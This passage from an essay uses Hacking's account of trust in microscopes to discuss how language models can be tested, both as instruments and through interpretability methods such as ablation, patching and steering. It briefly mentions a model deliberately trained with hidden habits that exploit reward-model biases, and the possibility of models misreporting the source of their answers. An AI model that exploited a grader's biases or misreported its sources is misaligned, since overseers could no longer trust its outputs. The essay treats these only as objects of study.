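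A later experiment with the same kind of instrument illustrates Gelfert's point. In 2016 a group in Delft led by Sander Otte covered copper with a layer of chlorine atoms with gaps in it. When they moved a chlorine atom into a neighbouring gap, the gap moved to where the atom had been, and they stored a kilobyte of data in the gaps' positions. They controlled the gaps as successfully as Eigler and Schweizer had controlled the atoms.

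A technician who knew no chemistry could learn to do both jobs. If a mark in the picture repeatedly went where she sent it, she could conclude that the picture had something to do with the surface. She would have good reason to believe that she had rearranged something there, and roughly where. But she couldn't tell from her success whether the mark was an atom or a gap. In Delft, she might think that something had moved left when an atom had moved right.

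## What prompting can test when a language model is the instrument

A person can look at a cell through a lens or study the lens itself, and people use language models in both ways. When a nurse asks a model for the maximum daily dose of a drug, the model is her instrument, and she takes its answer as information about the drug. When a researcher asks the same question to find out how the model arrives at its answers, the model is the specimen. A wrong dose is useless to the nurse, but the researcher may learn more from it than from a right one. Hacking was writing about trust in instruments, so his arguments apply most directly to the nurse, who wants to know whether she can trust the answer without understanding how the model produced it.

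A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, and a computer adjusts the weights each time to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the network further to give useful answers, and usually keep the weights fixed after that. When someone types a prompt, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps until the answer is complete. Apart from chance in how the software picks tokens, the answer depends only on the weights and the text the model is given.

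The knowledge a model gains in training is therefore static and can go out of date (*Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, 2026). Many systems can now browse the internet before they answer (*Bypassing Document Ingestion*, 2026), but browsing adds text to the prompt and does not change the model's weights.

With a microscope, light travels from the specimen to the eye while the person is looking. When a model recalls a fact, the connection runs from the world to the people who wrote about it, from their writing to the model's weights, and from the weights to the answer. The step that involved the world ended before the user typed a question, so the user is like someone looking at an old photograph of a slide.

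### Changing the question and changing the thing

Hacking's biologist learned about a cell by injecting fluid into it. When a nurse asks a language model about a drug dose, rewording the prompt changes how she uses the instrument, much as refocusing a microscope does, but it does nothing to the drug. Rewording can still expose an error, because if one wording gives 3 grams and another gives 4, at least one answer is wrong. If both give 4 grams, she has learned less, because the same weights produced both answers. A mistake that was common in the training text could easily appear however she words the question.

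*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which researchers collected eight candidate answers to each of a set of medical exam questions. Even when all eight agreed, the answer was wrong 13 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the exam. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous answers. Adding retrieved text that argued against the answer overturned 14 to 26.5 per cent of the wrong answers and only 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of the right ones.

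This test is weaker than it sounds. On one exam, the model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B got 6.2 per cent of its unanimous answers wrong. The added text overturned 15.4 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.7 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 unanimous answers, the added text would overturn about 10 of the 62 wrong ones and 35 of the 938 right ones. Most of the overturned answers would have been right, and about 52 wrong ones would remain.

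When a user supplies a document, she can change what the answer is about. Suppose she gives the model a company report that lists sales of 40 million dollars, asks for the sales figure and gets 40 million. The model might have taken the figure from the report or recalled it from training, and the answer would look the same either way. To test this, she changes 40 to 60 in a copy of the report and asks again in a new conversation. If the answer is now 60 million, the figure in the report made the difference, since she changed nothing else. She can repeat both versions a few times to check that the difference wasn't due to chance.

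This is a full intervention, and it is easier to check than the biologist's because the user can read both the report and the answer without the model's help. But it tests only how well the model reads documents. If an accountant typed the wrong figure into the report, a model that passes the test will repeat the mistake.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, ran a similar test on four models, using 155 simple facts. They put a one-sentence document before each question, sometimes a false one such as "The capital of France is Tokyo." They told the models to follow a relevant document even when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. In at least 92 per cent of the runs with false documents, the models gave the false answer and, when asked, named the document as its source. When the document was about something else, they usually answered correctly.

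They also tested what happens when someone asks a model where its answer came from. After the model had answered, they deleted its stored record of the document or replaced it with an irrelevant one, then asked about the source. The reply never changed. It was still accurate, because the record was intact when the model answered, but the model had not checked its answer against the document again. Even if the model isn't misreporting strategically, a user who asks "Did you get that from the report?" only gets another reading from the same instrument, so changing the figure in the report is a better test.

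The researcher also has to choose the right output to measure. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) inserted a paragraph about a specific risk, such as a large settlement payment, into filings from twelve American companies, and compared its effect with that of a neutral paragraph of the same length. In a filing of 2,000 tokens, the risk paragraph raised their main model's probability of recommending a sale by 3.2 percentage points. As they added unrelated text, the effect became too small to distinguish from that of neutral text somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and it stayed that way up to 128,000. Even at that length, the model could still retrieve the facts about the risk for all twelve companies when asked directly.

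A user who changed the settlement figure and asked the model to quote it would conclude that the model was working, but that would be true only of its quoting, not of its recommendation. When Liu and Liu placed a short, structured restatement of the risk just before the request for a judgment, the effect at full length rose to 8.5 points. So the failure was not permanent, but testing only whether the model could repeat what it had read would not have revealed it.

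A model might also be less faithful to a document that contradicts what it learned in training. This effect seems small. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), models wrote text from data that the researchers had partly falsified, and the text scored only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5 when the data was false. But a language model did the scoring, and the effect was three to four times larger with a different scoring model.

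Nobody can run the changed-document test on a fact that a model recalls from training. Suppose someone asks, with no document and no search, how many storeys a building has, and the model answers twelve. If the owner adds a thirteenth storey tomorrow, the model will still answer twelve, because changing the building doesn't change the model's weights. It would also still answer twelve if it had learned the number from a misprint, so the person asking can't tell from the unchanged answer whether the number came from the building or from a misprint.

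She could wait for a model trained after the building work and see whether it answers thirteen, but the developers will have changed much else by then. If the model can search, it may find the new number once somebody publishes it, but then it is reading a document again. If engineers connected a model to a thermometer, she could warm the bulb with her hand and watch the reported temperature rise. The limit therefore applies to recall, not to everything a language model does.

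### Questions with known answers

The person who asked about the building can check the model's answer by counting the storeys. She is better off than a microscopist in this respect, because much of what people ask language models about is observable even by van Fraassen's standard. She can also test the model on many questions whose answers she knows. Researchers call a standard set of such questions a benchmark, and it serves the same purpose as Hacking's lettered grid.

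The comparison fails if the questions and answers were in the training text, a problem known as contamination, because the model may then reproduce an answer it has in effect memorised. Similarly, a microscope with a tiny lettered grid painted on the inside of its lens would pass Hacking's test but show nothing of a cell.

A tester can avoid this by making up the material herself. If she invents a company and writes its report, she knows the right answers because she put them there, and the report can't have been in the training text. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and replaced the names, dates and numbers with invented ones, keeping the text consistent. For example, if an article listed fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. They wrote twelve questions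 for each article and made ten invented versions of it.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions when a question required reasoning and its answer had changed. The largest drop for any model on any type of question was 15.7 percentage points. But when the models got an invented version wrong, they rarely gave the answer from the real article, so familiarity with the subject seems to have helped them in some way that wasn't just recalling answers. *FinVerBench* (2026) cites a more extreme result by Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who altered financial statements and found that models' predictions fell to chance. In both cases, a score on familiar material would have overstated how well the model handles unfamiliar material.

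Questions about recent events carry a similar risk. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 forecasting questions. For some questions, at least one model forecast the outcome with near certainty, which suggested that the outcome had already appeared in its training text. Removing those questions left 414.

Anyone can check Hacking's grid against the large drawing it came from, but a benchmark's answer key depends on the people who wrote it and is sometimes wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 models had answered incorrectly. On a few of these, all or nearly all the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and flaws in the test caused at least some of that agreement.

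Suppose the tester avoids all these problems. She draws 300 questions at random from those she will want to ask, looks up the answers, and finds that the model gets every one right. She can then be about 95 per cent confident, without any theory of how the model works, that its error rate on such questions is below 1 per cent.

Estimating a model's reliability from a sample of questions depends on drawing the sample at random. But people most need an instrument for questions whose answers they can't look up, and nobody can include those in the sample. The microscopist takes a similar step when she goes from letters she can read by eye to smaller ones she can't. However, sizes lie on a single scale, so she can approach the unchecked ones gradually and use Abbe's limit to estimate roughly where the microscope will fail. Questions have no such scale, so it is hard to say how far a new question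 is from the tested ones. A model that correctly answers 300 questions about common drugs may or may not be reliable about rare ones.

Such a step can go badly wrong, as an example from astronomy shows. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder 2026) describes a network that learned to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe from the properties of a single galaxy. It was accurate to about 10 per cent. But when researchers trained it on galaxies from either of two families of simulations, they could not use it on galaxies from the other, even though both families were meant to represent the same kind of universe. The network's good test scores did not reveal this problem.

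### When models make the same mistake

If the nurse can't look up a dose, she may ask a second model and take comfort when the answers match. By Hacking's reasoning, the match should reassure her only if the two models are unlikely to make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Their wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, wrong answers matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for random choices.

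Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. This is a problem for the nurse, because more accurate models tend to be less useful for checking one another. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them, but anyone comparing the two would probably have been using one instrument twice.

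To see how much this matters, suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. The table gives the results if the models' errors are independent, if the models tend to choose the same wrong options, and if they also tend to get the same questions wrong.

| Assumption | Both right | Same wrong answer | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, wrong options picked at random | 64% | 1.3% | 2% |
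| Independent errors, same wrong option 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| When one errs, the other errs half the time, with the same wrong option 60% of the time | 70% | 6% | 7.9% |

Under the last assumption, a match is still better evidence than one model's answer, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time. But about four times as many matching answers are wrong as would be if the models erred independently.

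Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems that every model had attempted. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, the chance of all 67 failing on a given problem would have been about 1 in 150 billion billion. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. That was about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs of models' errors, so even someone who had measured every pair would have underestimated how often all the models fail together. With only 17 such problems, the exact figure is uncertain.

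These models all failed, but they didn't necessarily give the same wrong answer. On questions about Colombian law, however, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

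Nobody has fully explained why models share errors. Overlapping training text is an obvious possible cause, and it would correspond to the fixative in the mesosome case. Some questions may also lead quite different models to the same wrong answer, much as a bacterial membrane may buckle in the same place whatever disturbs it. Microbiologists could leave out the fixative, but leaving out part of the training text means training another model, which few people can afford.

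*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement among different models can identify correct reasoning better than models trained specifically to grade each step. The method fails when all the models agree on a wrong answer. In one chemistry problem, all four models followed the same convention about units and gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Adding more models that followed this convention would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

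Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors of models that judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Google's models had a correlation of 0.40 with one another. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a less accurate one whose weights are public.

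Whether two models make independent errors also depends on the task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while most of the other models correlated at about 0.90. In the forecasting study, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. The studies used different model versions and measured error differently, so the two figures don't contradict each other, but they show that nobody can certify a pair of models as independent for every task and version. The nurse would need to know how often the two make the same mistake about doses.

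She can learn something about this without knowing how either model works. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's, which is a sign of shared patterns. They corrected this measure for how often each character appeared. On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs of models whose texts were least alike had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs whose texts were most alike.

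The relationship was weak for individual pairs, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Still, a technician could run this kind of test on two microscopes. It requires some statistics but no explanation of what happens inside the models.

### Trusting a model without a theory of it

Doboszewski and Elder cite Hacking's chapter on microscopes in arguing that astronomers who make images of black holes can sometimes trust machine learning without understanding how it works. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to imitate one the size of the Earth. The telescopes sample the incoming waves so sparsely that many very different images fit the data, and an algorithm has to fill in what is missing. Astronomers collect data faster than they can analyse it, so they would like to use neural networks for this, although nobody can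 follow in detail how such a network reaches its result.

Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers may trust such a method if its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities and its users keep track of biases that the design could introduce. In domains they have already explored, astronomers must also test the algorithm against established results. If they want to go beyond those domains, its results must agree with those of independent methods as well. When a method meets these conditions, Doboszewski and Elder see little need to explain its inner workings. Their position is close to reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a generally reliable process produced it. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies reliabilism to algorithms.

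Doboszewski and Elder use PRIMO as an example of a method with an independence problem. PRIMO produced a sharper version of the 2019 image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 by filling gaps in the data with patterns learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots. Its developers had to assume a mass for the black hole to make the snapshots. They took that mass partly from the 2019 results, which came from the same observations, so any agreement between the new image and the old one is partly due to that assumption. PRIMO also shows detail finer than the telescopes can resolve, and Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on that detail because no independent method can check it.

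The nurse would struggle to meet their conditions. She usually can't inspect a commercial model's training text, so she can't tell what it covers or how it is biased. For common drugs, she can check the model's answers against a printed reference book. For a new drug, she needs an independent source, and a second language model may not be independent. Under these conditions, she can trust the model mainly where she could have looked up the answer anyway. That can still save her a lot of work, because after checking 300 answers she need not look up the next 3,000 of the same kind. The astronomers hope to save work in a similar way.

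Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, gives a reason for more caution. An ordinary measuring instrument turns input into output in a fixed way that its makers chose on physical grounds. A learned instrument gets this relation from its training data, so the choice of data and training goals becomes part of the measurement, and most users can't see those choices. Calibration then shows how the instrument performs on data like the calibration data, but may show little about other data. Replication is also harder to interpret, because two systems that look identical from outside may differ in their training or later updates.

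The last point applies to the nurse's 300 questions. A microscope that showed the grid correctly on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, unless it gets damaged. But a company can replace the model behind a website overnight and keep the name, in which case the nurse tested a different instrument from the one she is now using. She could repeat the test after each update, if the company announces them. Žliobaitė concludes that calibration, replication and peer review are no longer enough by themselves and that people remain responsible for judging the results, but she doesn't conclude that scientists should avoid learned instruments.

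Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* against the idea that machine learning lets scientists do without theory, using "theory" broadly to include any prior understanding of the subject. AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, is the main example of success, and its developers used theory at every stage. They gave it comparisons of related proteins from different species, because parts of a protein that change together in evolution are often in contact, and they penalised it during training for predicting chemical bonds with impossible shapes.

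The example of failure comes from the study of gene activity in single cells, where researchers squeeze measurements of thousands of genes into a flat, coloured plot and read groups of cells off it. They have recommended this method as data-driven and free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it by putting a simple shape of known structure through the same steps. The plot hid the original shape and showed groups that weren't there.

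Both examples fit Hacking's view better than Andrews's conclusion might suggest. AlphaFold shows that people need theory to build a good instrument of this kind, as Hacking said of microscopes. Chari and Pachter exposed the bad plots by using an object whose shape they already knew, much as someone might test a lens with a lettered grid. A person could see that the shape was wrong without understanding the mathematics that distorted it. But Andrews has a point about users, because somebody had to realise that biologists were reading distances and groupings from the plot before they could know what to test. Similarly, the nurse needs to know enough about drugs to include questions about children and about patients with kidney disease.

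She might not be any safer if someone could explain how the model reaches its answers. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) distinguish between using such an explanation to justify trust in a model's predictions and using it to show that the world works the way the model does. A good record of predicting something gives people reason to believe the model's next prediction of it, with or without an explanation. But even combined with a perfectly accurate account of the model's workings, that record can't show that the world works the same way. Scientists need evidence from outside the model for that, such as experiments on the thing itself.

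People can rely on a barometer to predict storms after watching it for a few years, but a complete description of its spring and dial wouldn't tell them how storms form. Similarly, someone who examined the inner workings of a model that always gave the right dose might learn exactly how it produces the number and still not know why a higher dose is dangerous.

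## What ablation can test when a language model is the specimen

Researchers need tools other than microscopes to look inside a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared such tools to the microscopes that first showed people cells. They warned against taking the comparison too literally, because the units these tools pick out, unlike cells, are not well defined.

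The comparison also fails in a way that helps the researcher, who doesn't need a lens to see a model's parts. The computer running the model can record every activation, meaning every number the network computes on the way to its answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, passes on 4,096 numbers per token from each of its 32 layers, or about 1.3 million for a ten-token prompt. Researchers don't have to ask whether those numbers are really in the model, as Skaer asked about the dots in platelets, but finding out what they do is hard.

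### Removing, swapping and pushing

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and seeing how the output changes. The researcher usually sets the component's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. A network small enough to work out by hand shows that the choice matters. Its inputs are two switches, p and q, each 1 when on and 0 when off, and its output should be 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. It computes

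A = p + q

B = p + q − 1, or 0 if that is negative

output = A − 2B

Over the four possible settings of the switches, B is 1 once and 0 three times, so its average is 0.25.

| Switches | A | B | Normal output | Output with B set to 0 | Output with B set to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Setting B to zero changes the output only when both switches are on, which suggests that B handles that case. Setting B to its average also affects the case where one switch is on, because the output becomes 0.5, halfway between yes and no. A researcher who reports that B "matters" for an input therefore has to say what she replaced B with.

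Ablation can also miss a component that matters, because another component may take over its work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, mention work by McGrath and colleagues on backup components in language models, which are normally quiet but become active when another component is ablated. Similarly, people who donate a kidney usually stay healthy because the other kidney does more, even though the donated kidney was working too.

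In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from another run. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, she runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and inserts the stored activation at the same component. If the model continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

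Steering adds something to an activation instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the list of numbers, or activations, at some layer, v is a list of the same length called the steering vector, and λ sets how strongly v is applied. To find a vector for cheerfulness, for example, the researcher can average the activations for cheerful prompts and subtract the average for gloomy ones.

### From Texas to California

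A researcher could ablate one neuron at a time, but most neurons respond to many unrelated things. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to undo this mixing. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. One public set for Llama 3.1 8B has 32,768 features per layer, eight for every number in the original activation.

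Lindsey and colleagues used a related tool, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. It imitates the calculations of a model's neurons using features instead, so researchers can graph which features raised or lowered which others on a particular prompt. On an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original in only 50 per cent of cases, in a sample that left out the easiest predictions. For a single prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the imitation may still reach its answer differently from the original. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model.

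One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both a path through features for Texas and a direct connection.

The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effect of any intervention. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features for saying a capital, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

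They also ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Then they went back to the Dallas sentence, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku output "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The swap is better evidence than the inhibition alone. Almost any damage might make a model output the wrong capital, but if damage made Haiku's answer a random choice among the other 49 state capitals, the answer would be "Sacramento" only about 2 per cent of the time. The swap doesn't show that these features stand only for Texas. One of them responds particularly to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with the question.

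Another experiment tested where in the text a feature matters. The researchers gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them there and added a feature for "green", the probabilities for the last word changed. Doing the same at other tokens had no effect. If the added feature just pushed Haiku towards saying "green", adding it at other tokens should have worked too.

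Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method had worked on them, and they say it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is also automatic, because their procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer have to respond directly as the graph predicts. Van Fraassen's worry about instruments that agree because people adjusted them to agree applies here. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the words Haiku produces.

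In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another with what happened when they ablated the first feature. The rankings of estimated and measured influence correlated at 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. But when they disturbed the imitation and the original in the same way, the results diverged more with each layer.

### What a network allows that a cell does not

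If Hacking's biologist bursts a cell, she has to start again with another, which will be slightly different. A researcher studying a language model can turn off the random choice of tokens, run the same prompt again and get the same activations. She can then change one activation and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

Setting an activation meets most of Woodward's conditions for an intervention almost automatically, because the software overrides whatever the network would have computed and leaves everything earlier in the network unchanged. The researcher can still go wrong in describing what she changed. She certainly changed a list of numbers, but if she says she changed which state the model was representing, she is assuming that those numbers carry nothing else that could affect the answer.

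Researchers can also build networks whose workings they know, much as microscopists make lettered grids. The switch network is one example. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. An interpretability tool that can't find the program in such a network has failed a fair test, but one that finds it may still fail on networks trained on text, which are much less tidy.

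Lindsey and colleagues studied a model closer to an ordinary one, which researchers had trained to have odd habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". The habits matched known biases in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and the model had features for these biases. The graph showed that the bias features promoted "chocolate" only weakly, and less than features for things like herbs did. But when the researchers steered against the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

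The people who trained this model knew what habit they had given it but not how the network would produce that habit. Researchers can therefore use the model to test whether a tool detects the habit, but not whether the tool's description of the mechanism is correct.

### States that no prompt produces

A researcher can set activations to any value, so she can put a model into states it would never reach by itself. The Dallas experiment did this by setting features to negative values, which they never have in a normal run.

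Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steering almost always does this too. Only finitely many prompts fit within a given length, and each produces particular activations, like dots on a sheet of paper. Steering shifts one of these dots. Under fairly ordinary assumptions, the probability that it lands exactly on another dot is zero, even if the steering vector comes from averages of the model's own activations. If someone chooses a vector that does hit another dot, the steered run and the run on that dot's prompt will almost certainly diverge at the next token.

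The theorem is less damaging to steering than it sounds. It applies even to a push too small to change a single word of the output, because that push still moves the model into a state that no prompt produces exactly. It matters more how far the steered state is from any state a prompt can produce, and Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

Their experiments on three small open models give some idea of the distance. They used a method that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every possible token at each position. It recovered every prompt from normal activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers took the nearest token anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which doesn't produce the steered behaviour.

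This search covered only prompts as long as the original, so they also tried longer ones containing up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With enough examples, the model began to behave as if it had been steered, but its activations moved further from the steered activations.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, think prompting and steering have more in common. They treat both as ways of changing one belief, for example about what sort of character the model should answer as. If o is the odds the model gives to that character, then

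log o = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples in the prompt, b is the starting point, and a, γ and α are numbers fitted to the model's behaviour. Suppose b is −4, a is 2, and γ and α are both 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples to reach even odds, because 0.5 × √64 is 4. With a steering strength of 1, it needs only 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with questions about whether the model would say certain things. The equation's predictions for steering strengths not used to fit it had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. The equation fails when steering is very strong, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

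Mishra and colleagues answer that similar behaviour doesn't require similar internal states. This seems right, and it means the two findings are compatible, since the equation predicts outputs and the search compared activations. A researcher can use the equation to predict what a steered model will say, but needs more evidence to learn from steering how the model normally works.

Experiments on unnatural states can still provide such evidence. In 1889, Oskar Minkowski and Joseph von Mering removed the pancreas from dogs, which then developed diabetes. The operation left the dogs in a highly unnatural state, but physiologists learned from it that the pancreas prevents diabetes in healthy dogs.

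Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that patching in all of a layer's activations from another prompt of the same length has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt. This leaves the model in a state that a real prompt produces, but it doesn't show which part of the layer matters. To find out, the researcher has to copy less, and the resulting mixture of two runs may be a state that no prompt produces.

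### When a part does more than the whole

Makelov and colleagues showed that copying part of an activation can go wrong in a surprising way. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, x and y, and the later layers use only y. The activation is (2, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (0, 0) for the Colosseum prompt. Copying the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run doesn't change the answer, because it changes only x.

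Now suppose she copies only the part that lies along the diagonal, where x and y are equal. The activation (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so she copies (1, 1). This raises y from 0 to 1, and the model may output "Paris". She might conclude that the diagonal direction encodes the landmark's location, when she has actually switched on a pathway that the model wasn't using.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in real language models. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They used a search method that learns which direction to patch. It found one that seemed to carry the names' positions, but in a component that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction elsewhere that did carry this information and confirmed its role with further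 experiments.

They report a similar problem with editing facts. A small change to a model's weights can change what it states as a fact even if the model didn't store the fact in those weights, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Microbiologists made a similar mistake when they took mesosomes, which specimen preparation had created, for natural parts of the bacterial cell.

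Other researchers dispute that these pathways are idle. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could also describe them as two active pathways that cancel out. In the example, copying (1, −1) lowers y by as much as copying (1, 1) raises it. But Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that so many components would contain pairs that cancel perfectly.

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a check that works under either description. They compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the example, the two effects are +1 and −1, which add up to 0.

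This happens often. On a benchmark called CausalGym, the most common search method typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. In a film-review task on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the direction this method found just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

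Most of this excess arises because the search is trained to make the effect as large as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, which removed most of the excess just before the output in all fourteen models they tested. Deeper inside the network, the usual search also found effects where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

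Copying the whole activation involves no training, so it can't produce an excess of this kind. It serves much the same purpose as looking at bacteria without a fixative. A technician could do it without knowing how the model works.

### Coffee, coffins and tennis

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's earlier results on features using Llama 3.1 8B and public sparse autoencoders, and the basic method worked. One feature responded to text about coffee in English, German and Japanese. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but when they strengthened the feature, it wrote about coffee.

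Other features were less reliable. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at a strength of 2. Strengthening a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" made the model give the American robin as its example of a bird. A feature supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens. Five features in one layer had coffee-related labels, but their responses to fifty carefully chosen terms didn't match the differences between the labels.

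The feature in the paper's title was labeled "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This confirmed that the feature had more to do with the letters "coff" than with the drink. The intervention had worked, and the error was in the label, which a language model had written after reading passages in which the feature was active.

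Ronge and colleagues looked for failures, so their examples show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are. They also let the model choose its words with some randomness and used a single random seed, so the tennis feature might not have produced soccer with another seed. Even so, the results are a good reason not to trust a feature's label until someone has tested what the feature does.

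*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of getting two of Google's Gemma models to write about a given concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked better than any method of steering, and sparse autoencoders did poorly. These results count against steering as a way to control a model. They matter less for finding out what a feature does, since steering can reveal a feature's effect even when it controls the model poorly.

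### Tools that read the same numbers

Interpretability tools, like microscopes, might agree because they share a fault. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, set out what agreement between tools requires. Each tool should give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of clearly different ones. Tools with different weaknesses should then agree when applied to the same case, and stop agreeing when one of them is applied to a different case.

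Tools can fail these tests. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In an experiment that Schuster and Boge cite, researchers made such maps for trained networks and for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Most methods gave very similar maps for both. Several saliency methods could therefore agree with one another without showing anything about what a network had learned.

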